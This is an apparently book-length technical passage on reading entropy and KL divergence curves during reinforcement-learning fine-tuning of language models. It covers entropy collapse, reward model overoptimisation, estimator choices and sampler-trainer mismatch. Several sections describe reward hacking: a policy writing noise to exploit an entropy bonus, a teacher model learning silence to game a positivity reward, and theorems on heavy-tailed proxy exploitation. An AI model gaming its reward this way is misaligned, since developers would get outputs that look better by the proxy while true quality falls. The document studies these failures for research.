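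To test this, the researchers added a training term that pushes the features of right and wrong attempts apart. This stabilised training and raised success by about 3 points on each task for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A Llama model that ended at 0% under plain GRPO reached 79.7% with the added term. These results support the explanation, although separating the features might also help for other reasons.

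Repetition and hallucination could persist from one cycle to the next, so a model may still show both after its entropy has returned to normal.

### Five attempts to control one agent's entropy

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and tried several ways of controlling its entropy.

| Run | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled |
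| v2 | Large entropy bonus | Entropy exploded and the text became incoherent |
| v3 | Smaller entropy bonus | Accuracy peaked briefly, then entropy exploded more slowly |
| v4 | Looser upper limit on updates | Entropy collapsed later than in v1 |
| v5 | Clip-Cov | Entropy swung up and down, then eased from about 0.73 to 0.64 |

An entropy bonus rewards the model for unpredictable output. If the bonus is large enough, the policy learns to exploit it by writing noise instead of answering questions, because noise earns a higher total reward.

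Verma concludes that no constant bonus can work, because the downward pressure on entropy changes during training. A bonus that balances the pressure at step 50 might be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400. This is plausible, but two failed runs aren't enough to establish it. The book is also inconsistent about v3, which it describes elsewhere as drifting back towards collapse. Cui and colleagues did keep entropy stable with an ordinary bonus.

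Verma regards v5, which used Clip-Cov, as the success of the series, although Clip-Cov later broke down in the 7B run by Yu and colleagues. Verma first reported that entropy had settled at 0.73, then corrected this when it kept falling. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another. Verma's tests had about 36 questions each at the time, so these gains amount to roughly three and two more correct answers. Verma also lists a new reward as part of v5, so Clip-Cov may not explain all of the improvement.

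Entropy also stayed high or stable in some of Verma's less successful runs. In a version of the search agent without Clip-Cov, entropy remained high while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. Verma also trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. In one run, entropy was stable while reward declined. Another run remained stable for 146 steps, but the model didn't learn, which Verma attributes to tasks that were too hard for it.

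### Steering entropy along a chosen curve

Some newer methods set a target for entropy and correct the policy whenever entropy moves away from it. Petrenko and colleagues do this by adjusting either the advantages or the limits on how much each token's probability can change. The resulting models performed better and later learned a new environment better, which suggests they had kept more of their plasticity.

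*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Entrocraft, a method that lets the entropy target change during training. Entrocraft discards some of the model's answers before each update. If entropy is below the target range, it drops answers with positive advantages, because reinforcing answers the model is already likely to give lowers entropy. If entropy is above the range, it drops answers with negative advantages.

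The researchers used this method to compare three schedules for the entropy target, training a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems. One schedule kept the target at 0.5, and the other two lowered it from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, one linearly and the other along a cosine curve. The fixed target worked until about 200,000 training samples, after which entropy fluctuated sharply and performance dropped. By then the model made few mistakes, so each attempt to raise entropy relied on a handful of wrong answers. With both falling targets, the model kept improving beyond 400,000 samples, and the linear schedule did slightly better.

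A comparison of Entrocraft with Clip-Cov suggests that a late rise in entropy can reduce accuracy, though not on every test. Clip-Cov's entropy exploded after 300,000 samples. By 400,000, its accuracy had fallen from 79.7% to 77.5% on MATH-500 but risen from 14.2% to 15.0% on AIME 2025. With Entrocraft's straight-line entropy target, accuracy rose on both tests, from 79.3% to 79.9% and from 14.8% to 16.2%. Entrocraft also changes which answers the model learns from, so the shape of the entropy curve may not explain the whole difference.

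### Whether a healthy range transfers

The published ranges of healthy entropy differ too much for developers to take the range from one task and set an alarm at its edges on another. Entropy in Verma's v5 stayed above about 0.64. A developer who used that as a lower limit would have stopped the best run of Li, Wang and colleagues near its beginning.

Verma's own experiments differ even more. For one set of runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, Verma's example of a healthy run has entropy of at least 0.5 and reward of at least 0.8. In another set, on a 30-billion-parameter model that used only about 3 billion parameters for each token, the highest entropy that each method could sustain ranged from 2.68 to 3.84, so a threshold of 0.5 would have been useless.

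Such differences arise partly from the kind of text an agent writes. If half of an agent's tokens belong to fixed commands with almost no uncertainty and the rest average 0.6 nats, the dashboard shows an average of about 0.3. An agent that writes only ordinary prose at 0.6 nats would look twice as uncertain.

Training behavior also depends on the model. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar training curves for Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 but very different ones for a distilled Llama model. InternLM, another open model, consistently collapsed under plain GRPO, even after extra data filtering and tuning.

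The number format can also change the entropy curve. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds the model's outputs to BF16, a 16-bit format, which makes changes in token probability look slightly too large on average. Rare tokens whose probability should rise therefore reach the upper limit on updates too early, which lowers entropy.

Verma recommends comparing entropy only within a family of similar runs. A team starting on a new task therefore has to find its own healthy range by checking which entropy levels go with good held-out scores.

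## Rising KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence from the starting model rises in almost every run that accomplishes anything, and how far it rises depends on the training method, the task and the length of the answers. It is therefore not necessarily easier to interpret than entropy, even though it compares the policy with a fixed point.

### What the number counts

KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the policy's answers have become, so at 3 nats a typical answer is about 20 times as probable as it was under the starting model. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) interpret a similar quantity as a measure of how strongly, on average, the policy's outputs would show an observer that they did not come from the starting model.

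Any change from the starting behaviour makes the divergence positive. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 20% to 80%, the divergence on that problem is at least 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83 nats, whatever the training method. It is usually higher, because the wording of the model's answers changes too.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Dashboards usually show KL(policy‖start), which averages over the policy's answers, while KL(start‖policy) averages over the starting model's. The table compares them for a model with two ways of solving a problem.

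| Change in one method's share | KL(policy‖start) | KL(start‖policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| Rises from 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The usual curve, KL(policy‖start), therefore responds strongly to new behaviour and weakly to lost behaviour. Even if the policy in the first row stopped using the method entirely, KL(policy‖start) would be at most ln 2 (0.69 nats), while KL(start‖policy) would be infinite.

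Software may also report the divergence per token or per answer. In the log from *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, it rises from 0.0040 to 0.0224 nats per token. The answers are 213 and 224 tokens long, so this tiny-looking rise amounts to one from about 0.9 to 5.0 nats per answer. The two figures can also move in opposite directions. If answers grow from 500 to 2,000 tokens while the divergence per answer doubles from 5 to 10 nats, the per-token figure halves, from 0.010 to 0.005.

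### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as the divergence grows. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained GPT-3 policies to maximise a proxy's score, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

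With the starting model's gold score set to zero, the reinforcement learning results closely followed

R = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gold score, d is the square root of KL(policy‖start), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it gives these values:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | True score |
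|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 24.2 | 4.92 | 1.00 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10.00 | −1.51 |

The true score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, where ln d = α/β − 1, and falls back to zero at 54.6 nats. In the experiments, KL divergence rose throughout training, and the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall, so neither curve shows where the gold score peaks. In the table, the true score is the same at 1 nat and at 24.2 nats, although the policy is improving at the first point and getting worse at the second.

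A developer who knew α and β could stop at the peak, but β depends on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that β was smaller for larger proxy reward models, while α hardly changed. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats, so a reading of 15 nats would be past the first peak but short of the second. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same divergence.

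New human judgements would change the relationship again. Gao and colleagues consider a run split into k equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model. If the constants stay the same and d adds up across stages, the final score is βd ln k higher than in a single run. At 54.6 nats, the score in the single-run example has fallen back to zero, while a four-stage run would score 5.1. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it shows how much the meaning of a KL reading could depend on the reward.

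They also warn against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods. Besides reinforcement learning, they tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of only 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. KL divergence is a poor basis for comparison partly because it can grow through changes unrelated to the reward, such as a new habit of wording.

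The researchers chose the best-of-n formula, R = d(α − βd), using data up to about 6 nats, and it remained accurate up to 10 nats, which is a fairly demanding test. They also checked that the reinforcement learning formula held at higher divergences than those used to fit it. Laidlaw and colleagues later reused the design, with a large reward model as the truth and a smaller one as the proxy, but didn't test the formula. Without a limit on divergence, their policy's true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2, which supports the general pattern. It is less certain how well either result applies to human judges, because reward models may share mistakes that people would notice.

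### Exploitation with little divergence

A policy can be unsafe even when its divergence is low. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. Suppose an exploit appears in 1% of the starting model's answers. Raising that to 10% takes as little as 0.14 nats of divergence per answer, or 0.0003 nats per token if answers are 500 tokens long. An exploit that is already common takes little divergence to adopt, as the three-answer example showed.

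Rare exploits can be cheap too, if their rewards are large enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for certain kinds of reward error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The proxy reward is an answer's true value plus an error.
2. Among the starting model's answers, the error has a heavy tail. Very large errors are rare, but their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.
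3. A policy can make answers with huge errors slightly more common. The larger the errors, the fewer such answers it needs to reach a given average reward.
4. With a heavy tail, the KL cost of adding those few answers approaches zero as the errors grow.
5. So for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy satisfies both.

If true value is not also heavy-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the starting model, because nearly all of its answers are unchanged.

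The next table shows why the tail matters. In each row, the policy gives answers with an error above t just often enough for them to add at least 10 to the average reward. The starting model gives such answers with probability 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

| Error threshold t | Share of the policy's answers above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
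| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same reward gets cheaper as the errors get larger. With the light tail, the cost stays near 10 nats.

The second premise may not hold for current reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the rewards looked roughly normal, which implies a light tail. They also searched for text with an unusually high reward. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The argument also doesn't apply to a pass-or-fail checker, whose rewards have a maximum.

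Even with a heavy tail, the theorem shows only that these policies exist, not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together in ordinary training. Their result is a good reason not to treat low divergence as proof of safety, but it is weak evidence that this failure is common.

### When the starting model is only an imitation

Cohen and colleagues argue that even if developers trust the people whose writing the starting model learned from, a KL limit only keeps the policy close to the model's imitation of those people. A careful imitator can't rule out a behaviour just because it has never seen people do it, especially in a new situation. Suppose people never do a certain harmful thing, but the starting model does it 1% of the time. A policy that also does it 1% of the time can have a KL divergence of zero from the starting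 model but an infinite KL divergence from the people.

For an idealised imitator, some policy can provably earn nearly the maximum reward with limited KL divergence from the imitator once something unprecedented has happened. The divergence needed depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes the event and the reward, so it is small when both are simple. More human data helps only very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep turning up.

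They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy learned to play a teacher, while the original model played the student, and the teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher's design limited its KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation. Even 20 nats is only 0.08 nats per token.

The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the KL budget. After that, the starting model also assigned a high probability to more silence, because it fit the pattern of the conversation, so staying silent added almost no KL. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching above that of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

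Longer conversations spread the same budget over more tokens, but silences didn't become less frequent, and with the 20-nat budget they became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token. The experiment shows how a policy can make a lasting change within a small divergence budget, but it doesn't confirm the whole theorem. It also involved only seven runs, and the researchers discarded one because the policy hadn't learned enough.

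### What a KL limit can achieve

A strict enough limit on KL divergence guarantees a limit on how much behaviour can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any behaviour can change by at most the square root of half the divergence in nats. If the divergence is 0.02 nats per answer, no kind of answer can become more than 10 percentage points more common. At 2 nats the inequality no longer rules out any change, and useful training often exceeds 2 nats.

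Looser limits can still help in practice, because a reward model is usually most accurate on answers similar to its training data. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in that data. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) note in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that a KL penalty can produce a good policy from a flawed reward when the starting policy is good enough, but they study cases where no such policy is available.

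Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in several settings, three of which appear below. The figures are true rewards, so higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Chatbot | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 16.37 | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on each action | 16.81 | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on visited states and actions | – | −1.25 | −48.9 |

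An ordinary KL penalty prevented severe exploitation in all three settings. In the glucose simulation, however, the policy trained with it did no better than the base policy, because small changes in dose add up over many decisions.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose measuring divergence over the states that a policy visits. This compares how often each policy reaches each situation and, in one version, what it does there. If the time spent at dangerous glucose levels rises from 0.1% to 50%, the divergence over states is at least 2.76 nats, even if the difference at each decision is small. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, this measure is equivalent to the ordinary one, so the table has no separate figure for it. The researchers expect the two to differ for agents that act over many turns or use tools.

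The table probably overstates how well all the penalties work, because it shows each one at the weight that gave the highest true reward. Developers can't choose the weight that way in practice. Divergence over states is also harder to calculate, and the researchers had to train a second network to estimate it.

Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring KL over states doesn't remove the heavy-tail problem either. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer another measure, χ² divergence, which averages the probability ratios (minus 1) instead of their logarithms. It therefore penalises a policy much more for giving answers that the starting model almost never gives. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² divergence stays at about 100 in every row while KL divergence falls to 0.01. On the chatbot task, a χ² penalty did slightly better than a KL penalty, with a true reward of 16.94.

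Their theory also suggests how strong the penalty should be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives a penalty weight proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. This factor is 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

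### Growth in successful runs

Limiting KL divergence protects against a bad reward model, but it can also hinder learning. *DAPO* leaves out the KL penalty because a model that learns long chains of reasoning may have to move far from its starting point. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) also uses an objective without the penalty by default. Steady growth in KL divergence is normal in such runs.

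In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA kept a small KL penalty while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours, in eight consecutive runs. When validation scores fell, or levelled off while KL divergence suddenly jumped, they replaced the penalty's reference model, initially a copy of the starting model, with a recent copy of the policy. They also reset the optimiser's record of past gradients.

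The final model beat the original by an average of 14.7 percentage points on maths, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format. Some of the validation problems used to guide the resets also came from the final benchmarks, so these scores are not fully held out. Still, the gains are large and cover several subjects, so it is unlikely that the policy was only drifting.

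*Scaling Up RL* says resets are needed because the KL penalty grows until it dominates the training objective. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), says the same of ProRL, where resets allowed training to continue beyond a few hundred steps. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. The NVIDIA team used a penalty weight of 0.0001, so even a divergence of 100 nats would lower the objective by only 0.01. Each reset also cleared the optimiser state, which may account for some of the benefit.

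Resetting the reference model to a copy of the current policy makes the KL curve harder to read. The curve drops to zero although the policy has not changed, and from then on it measures the distance from that copy. Adding up the KL from each stage doesn't give the full distance from the original model. Suppose the probability of a behaviour rises from one in a million to 1% before a reset, and from 1% to 50% after it. The KL is 0.08 nats in the first stage and 1.61 in the second, but the final policy is 6.2 nats from the original model.

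Some runs need the KL penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without one and that a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The paper suggests that the nature of its spatial reasoning problems may be the cause. A model can also lose abilities in a successful run as the divergence grows. For example, the problems that a later version of ProRL could no longer solve outnumbered the ones it had learned to solve.

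### Forgetting old skills

KL divergence can also grow while a model loses skills unrelated to the training task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, science or tool use, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example answers). They then tested the model on unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at similar accuracy on the new task.

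They found that forgetting increased with KL(start‖policy), even when they measured the divergence only on the new task. A curve fitted to this relationship explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones. In the image network, KL(policy‖start), the direction dashboards usually show, explained 93%, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%.

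The proposed reason is that reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a starting model gives one correct answer 10% of the time, another correct answer 30% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the two correct ones, their probabilities become 25% and 75%, and KL(policy‖start) is 0.92 nats. Training the model to imitate examples that contain only the rarer correct answer would give the same accuracy but raise the KL divergence to 2.30 nats.

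Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised form of reinforcement learning finds the correct policy closest to the starting model. Real training may move the model further, since Sinha and colleagues found that it can favour one of several equally good answers. Shenfeld and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from the image network, where they could work out which correct labels would require the smallest divergence. Training the network to imitate those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that forgetting depends more on what a model learns to output than on which algorithm trains it.

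Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, but the link between forgetting and KL divergence was weaker. Across 18 combinations of model, training task and method, the correlation between KL(start‖policy) and accuracy lost on other tasks was 0.52, which accounts for only 27% of the variation. The rank correlation was similar, at 0.54, so a few extreme values don't explain the weak result.

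These five results show both the pattern and the exceptions. A negative loss, as with the arithmetic game Countdown, means accuracy on other tasks improved.

| Model and training task | Method | KL(start‖policy) | Accuracy lost on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | Reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | Imitating its own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
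| Llama 1B, general knowledge | Imitating a larger model | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | Reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Imitating its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |

For every model and task, reinforcement learning had both the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. But between the two kinds of imitation, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of six comparisons. Each comparison involves a single task, so pooling different tasks can't explain this. No fixed divergence threshold would have worked as a warning across tasks. The Llama model lost nothing at a divergence of 70.6, while the Qwen model lost 14 points at 3.0.

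It's unclear how much a KL penalty helps preserve old skills. *APO* (2025), which trained models on images and text, found that removing the penalty sped up learning but lowered scores on general benchmarks, and attributed the loss to forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that the trade-off between new and old skills in reinforcement learning was similar with or without the penalty, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They think old skills are preserved mainly by training on answers the current policy has just generated. In their simulations, however, this stopped protecting old skills when the new task was far enough from what the policy could already do.

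## KL readings produced by software and estimation

Training software usually estimates KL divergence from samples, and it may label several comparisons "KL". A KL curve can therefore move because of error in the estimate, or because two programs give different results for the same model.

### Three quantities called KL

| Distributions compared | What a rise suggests |
|---|---|
| Policy and starting model | Training has changed the model's outputs, for better or worse |
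| Policy and its own version from before the latest updates | Updates have become larger, or the training samples are older |
| Sampling program and training program, running the same weights | The two programs disagree more about the same model |

Only the first KL bears directly on reward and forgetting. A jump in the second is often a sign that the learning rate is too high. The third exists because most systems use one program to write answers quickly (the sampler) and another to calculate the updates (the trainer). ByteDance's training library verl (2025) calculates a KL of this kind, along with other measures of how much the two programs differ.

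### Estimating KL from samples

To estimate KL, software samples some text and compares how probable each model finds it. Let p be the policy's probability for a sampled token, q the reference model's, and r = q/p. The three common estimators, which go back to Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, are

k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½ (ln r)²

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

Suppose there are only two tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. The true KL(policy‖reference) is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats.

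| Estimator | Reading on the first token | Reading on the second token | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

k1 and k3 are right on average, while k2 is 23% too low. True KL divergence is never negative, but k1 is negative whenever the policy samples the second token. Even its average over ten samples is negative 7% of the time. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes a way to reduce this noise by using the whole next-token distribution at each position instead of only the sampled token.

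k3 is never negative, and it is much steadier than k1 when the two distributions are close. If the policy's probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the true KL would be 0.0002 nats. A single k1 reading would be about 0.02 or −0.02, while k3 would be about 0.0002 for either token. But k3 is slightly noisier than k1 in the 0.9 and 0.1 case.

The k3 estimate can also spike. If the policy writes a token that it gave a probability of 0.0001 and the reference gives 0.1, k3 for that token is 992. One such token among 100,000 adds about 0.01 nats to the average, enough to more than triple a reading of 0.004 nats per token. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that k3 spiked and derailed training, k1 estimates fell sharply below zero, and k2 remained stable. k3 may be less troublesome in ordinary language models, because diffusion models refine a whole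 text at once and their text probabilities are approximate.

### When the estimate becomes a penalty

Software uses the same estimate for the KL penalty, which it either subtracts from the reward or adds to the loss, the quantity it differentiates. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared these options on maths problems in *A Comedy of Estimators*, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion.

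| Estimator | Where it enters | Average effect of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Lowers KL(policy‖start) | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | None | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Can push the policy away from the start | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | Lowers KL(start‖policy) for each token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages to zero across sampled tokens, so it adds only noise. The two-token example suggests that k3 in the reward can move the policy further from the reference. The policy already uses the second token less often than the reference does, yet k3 penalises that token by 2.391 and the first by only 0.143, so training makes the second token even rarer. With k1 in the reward, the second token earns a bonus of 1.609, which moves the policy back toward the reference.

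Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward gave better results. At the lowest penalty weight, the Qwen model trained with it scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on maths and 19% higher on science questions, which the training didn't cover. Llama scored 16% higher on maths and 4% higher on science. GRPO commonly uses k3 in the loss, so a dashboard may show KL(policy‖start) while the penalty acts on KL(start‖policy).

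### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

These estimators also assume that the sampled tokens come from the policy being scored. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that k3 no longer estimates either direction of KL if the tokens come from a different policy. In practice the tokens usually come from a slightly different policy, because the sampler and the trainer compute slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.

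One reason is rounding. The 16-bit format BF16 can't represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Real programs keep more precision inside a sum, but they still add numbers in different orders and round the results. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model. After "The problem states", the sampler's most probable next token was "that", while the trainer's was a colon with a line break.

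*How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured an average difference of only 0.0008 nats per token for a standard BF16 sampler, which adds up to 4 nats over a 5,000-token answer. Some systems add a second source of mismatch by letting the sampler keep generating with old weights while the trainer updates them. In both cases, the training data don't come from exactly the policy being trained.

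### Growing mismatch in a 30-billion-parameter model

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, studied why this mismatch sometimes grows during training. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks a few of many subnetworks (experts) to process each token. At every step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 128 maths problems, and the software made four updates. They measured mismatch as the standard deviation, over all sampled tokens, of

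ρ = trainer's probability / sampler's probability

using the same weights in both programs.

The first experiment added a correction called truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution to the update by ρ, up to a cap. For example, if the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the sampler gives it 0.04, the sampler produces the token twice as often as the trainer would, so the correction halves its contribution. The correction doesn't bring the two programs closer to agreement on a given set of model weights. Mismatch still grew with the correction, but more slowly. Entropy also declined more slowly, and validation accuracy improved.

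The second experiment varied token clipping, which leaves a token out of an update once its probability has changed by more than a set limit. Developers use clipping to keep training stable, but here mismatch grew fastest with the tightest upper limit, 20%, and more slowly with limits of 24% and 28%. A method that clips whole answers showed no abnormal growth, although it clipped a far larger share of the data.

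Dong and colleagues then tried to cause the problem. They started from the stable method that clips whole answers and gave extra weight to tokens with a probability below 0.1. Even 20% extra weight made mismatch grow, and larger weights made it grow faster. Ignoring those tokens had a similar effect, but changing the weights at random did not have this effect.

Mismatch often gave the earliest warning of a collapse. Early in one run, it had risen noticeably while entropy and gradient size still looked normal. Mismatch was also easier to interpret than entropy, which later fell in some failing runs and rose in others. However, the researchers had deliberately distorted that run, and they don't report how often mismatch rises in successful runs.

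### Biased updates or rounding errors

Dong and colleagues attribute the growth to a bias in the training objective. Because the sampler chooses the tokens, the software in effect maximises the intended objective plus an extra term, the covariance between each token's contribution and 1/ρ. This term favours well-rewarded tokens to which the sampler gives too high a probability. They call maximising this term "objective-level hacking". Unlike exploitation of a proxy reward, it can happen even if the reward is perfect.

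The experiments show convincingly that biased token weights can make mismatch grow, but the explanation of how this happens is less certain. The software holds the ratio ρ fixed when it calculates an update, so the extra term favours tokens that the sampler already overrates but doesn't directly reward making the sampler overrate them more.

Numerical error also matters, because removing it can prevent a collapse. The paper that reported the "problem states" example also presents VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. It compares training the same 30-billion-parameter model with VeXact and with an ordinary sampler, using a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch. Validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with the ordinary sampler, but reached 0.534 with VeXact.

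The two explanations are compatible. Rounding creates the initial mismatch between the programs, and biased updates may then move the weights to values where the mismatch is larger. VeXact would prevent both, so its success can't show how much each contributes.

Numerical error doesn't always grow, though. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated it from the effect of old weights by having the trainer score each token with the sampler's weights as well as its own:

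ln(trainer now / sampler) = ln(trainer now / trainer with old weights) + ln(trainer with old weights / sampler)

The first term on the right comes from old weights and the second from numerical differences. The second term stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout training with an 8-bit sampler. The first term grew about a hundredfold when the sampler kept its original weights.

These runs lasted only 40 steps and used dense models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which may explain why the results differ from those of Dong and colleagues. They also found little growth in a dense model, where the mismatch rose by 2%, from 0.01059 to 0.01081, but in their mixture-of-experts model it rose by 88% over the same number of updates.

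Routing is a likely reason. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that differences in an ordinary model looked like BF16 rounding, while a mixture-of-experts model also had rare, very large differences. These large differences became more common when the two programs chose different experts at more layers. Uncertain tokens are affected most. If the trainer's odds for a token are twice the sampler's, ρ is about 1.01 when the token's probability under the trainer is 99%, but about 1.9 when it is 10%.

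### Fixes through precision and correction

Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so a probability of 0.994 has to be rounded to 0.992 or 0.996. Dong and colleagues simulated token probabilities in BF16 and in a 32-bit format, and the ratio between the two ranged from about 0.98 to 1.02. FP16, another 16-bit format, has steps an eighth as large over this range, but it can't represent numbers as large or as small as BF16 can. The VeXact paper cites two studies in which switching from BF16 to FP16 made training more stable.

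Li, Zhou and Lan list other fixes, including 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer, adding numbers in a fixed order, and replaying the sampler's choice of experts in the trainer. Exact agreement reduces speed somewhat. In the VeXact experiments, combining truncated importance sampling with discarding answers with large total mismatch came close to the exact sampler's results without changing the arithmetic.

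The right correction depends on why the sampler differs from the trained model. Li, Zhou and Lan tested score centring, which subtracts the average push that the sampler's token choices would give at each position. With an 8-bit sampler, the trained model reached 46.5% accuracy, the same as in normal training. With an outdated sampler, it reached only 12.2%. Also reweighting tokens by ρ raised this to 32.0%.

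### Checks before interpreting a KL curve

A KL curve can miss a failure caused by a mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. In one of the VeXact comparisons, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with an ordinary sampler saw its reward fall from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps. The k1 and k3 estimates of KL between the policy and its previous version stayed nearly flat, because the trainer had recalculated the previous version's probabilities itself and the sampler's probabilities never entered the comparison.

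Several checks can rule out such problems before anyone treats the curve as evidence about behaviour:

1. **Identify the comparison.** Find out which two distributions the curve compares, in which order, and which program supplied each probability. A curve that compares the sampler's recorded probabilities with themselves will always read zero.
2. **Look at the reading before the first update.** The policy and the starting model are then identical, so any KL between them comes from the software.
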